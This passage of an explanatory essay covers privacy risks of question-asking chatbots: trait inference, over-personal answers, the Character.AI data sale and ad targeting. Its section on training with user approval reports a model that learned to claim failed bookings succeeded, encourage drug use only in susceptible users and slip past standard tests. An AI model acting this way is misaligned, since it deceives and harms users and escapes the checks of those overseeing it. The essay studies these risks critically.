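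Participants who talked to the reciprocal chatbots often described them as supportive, and one planned to act on the chatbot's feedback. Zhan and colleagues did not measure whether people got better advice by revealing more. Earlier experiments with real people partly answer that question. Yes-or-no questions helped GPT-4 predict people's preferences, and clarifying questions made people feel better understood. Health advice requires some disclosure, since a fitness assistant can't allow for a knee injury the user hasn't mentioned.

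A chatbot's sympathetic manner gets users to answer useless questions as well as useful ones. A user who feels comfortable enough to mention an injury may also mention things that don't affect the advice.

### Traits that people never mention

Refusing to answer a question gives limited protection, because language models can infer many traits from ordinary text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had models read real Reddit users' comments and guess traits such as location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their first three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that people had labelled the 520 profiles by hand and could make such inferences too. The models' main advantage was that they were about 240 times faster and cost a hundredth as much.

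More recent figures come from conversations with a chatbot. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, guess three traits from the rest. Their results for each group work out to these overall shares of correct guesses:

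| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

The result for country is the least surprising, since writing in Portuguese is enough to suggest Brazil. For gender, the model improved on the simple guess by only about 10 percentage points. But for at least half the users whose country or gender it settled on correctly, the model needed only the first 5% of their messages.

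The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed many Pakistani and Nigerian users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It also put all 59 users aged 45 or over in younger age brackets. Such guesses expose personal details about users who fit the stereotypes and can lead a chatbot to act on false assumptions about the rest.

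Wrong guesses can also pile up. In a pilot with only two invented users, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave language models three facts about a user and had them maintain a profile over eight rounds. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended up with more than 120 inferred attributes. Instructions to keep earlier entries inflated these numbers. But under the same instructions, some smaller models dropped most of their entries from one round to the next, while the five models that accumulated the most dropped 5% or less.

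An information-gain bonus doesn't depend on whether the user states a trait or the user model infers it. A chatbot could therefore earn the bonus by steering the conversation towards topics that reveal someone's age or income, without asking about either. Limiting the number of questions would not prevent this, and neither would the disclosure-risk term in APA's formula, which applies only when a user answers a question.

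### Answers that are too personal

Once a chatbot knows something about a user, it has to judge when to mention it. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 synthetic users built from more than a million records of real social media activity, with invented private events added, such as a breakup or surgery. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, for example, the chatbot should not mention their interest in cosmetic surgery.

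The models had access to each user's past in different ways. Some read the full history, some read a summary they had written themselves, and some searched through files. The scores show how well they held back, with 100 as the maximum:

| Test | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary | Claude Opus 4.8, file search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
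| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 87.3 |
| Not bringing up a sensitive event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| Not repeating an interest in chat | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 80.5 |
| Not repeating an interest in a social media feed | 76.0 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 61.3 |

The models were generally good at leaving out irrelevant details but worse at leaving out sensitive ones. With the full history, Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of the sensitive cases. Using a summary cut this to 6.5%, but summaries don't reliably prevent disclosure, because GPT-5.5 withheld slightly less overall when it used one.

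Jiang and colleagues also varied the information they gave the models. When they removed the sensitive events from the full history, GPT-5.5's average score for restraint rose by 5.6 points and Gemini's by 2.0. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the summaries lowered the scores by 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively, while adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference. The models behaved worse when they had the sensitive information, as one would expect from Huang and colleagues' point about misused answers. A curiosity bonus rewards a chatbot for finding out about the surgery but not for being tactful about it later.

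Besides holding back, the models had to tailor their answers to the user, and none scored above 58 on this. Language models judged the answers, and no real users said which remarks would have bothered them, so the scores are a rough guide to what people would find invasive.

### Using what it learns against the user

A chatbot can also use information about people to get their approval in ways that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down on the users' behalf. Training then reinforced the approved answers.

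Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to earn approval. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the simulated user couldn't see the failure. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

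Few real people would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users susceptible to it. The others gave a thumbs up for sound advice. The model learned to use background details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the susceptible users.

The model got no direct reward for working out which users were susceptible, but doing so helped it get more approval, just as knowing a user's politics helped the polarizing recommender get more clicks. A bonus for identifying the user's type would reward this step directly. Rewarding the value of information instead wouldn't solve the problem if the designer measured value by the user's approval, because knowing who is susceptible would then be highly valuable.

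Such behaviour is hard to catch because most users never see it. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of theirs. The model trained with 2% susceptible users also scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

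The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and designed their feedback to be exploitable. The results show what training on approval can produce, but not how often. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues as evidence that a milder form of the problem occurs with real people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions.

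### Who ends up with the information

A user who tells a chatbot a secret is also trusting whoever later owns the records. People role-played with artificial characters on Character.AI, some for weeks or months, and the company stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and put its business up for sale.

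The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of the chats. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports their allegation that the company had promised never to sell users' data, and that the chats on offer included those of 2.1 million minors. An earlier group of 40 attorneys general had set nine conditions for handling the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft sale contract included none of these conditions.

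On December 2, Character.ai announced a winning bid of over $32 million for its platform, brand and AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User data passes to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. As of December 5, a court still had to approve the sale. The sale covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bid works out to about $1.50 per account for the whole business, which is a poor measure of how much harm a leaked conversation could do to the person who wrote it. An assistant that weighed disclosure risk before each question, as APA does, would have had to account for the possibility of bankruptcy and an unknown buyer.

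Advertising gives companies another reason to keep personal information, and some chatbots now carry ads. Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026), in *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, estimated how much different kinds of data improve the choice of ads. They analysed 10.3 million displays of ads in mobile apps to 439,157 people in a large Asian country. The data come from 2015, and the estimates rely on recorded clicks rather than a new live test:

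| Data used to choose ads | Increase in the share of ads clicked |
|---|---|
| Context, such as the app and time of day | 20.4% |
| Context and location | 28.7% |
| Context and past behaviour | 30.3% |
| All three | 41.5% |

People on the platform clicked on about 0.9% of ads, so adding location to the other data would bring roughly one extra click per thousand ads. Nearly all of that benefit came in the first 25 or so ads a person saw. After that, their past behaviour predicted their clicks well enough that location added little.

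The risk to privacy doesn't shrink in the same way, because a few location records can identify someone. Clicks also mainly benefit the advertiser and the platform, so even the early gains don't show that users benefited. Chatbots may not follow the same pattern, but their developers could run a similar comparison for each trait in a user model and delete those that no longer improve the answers.
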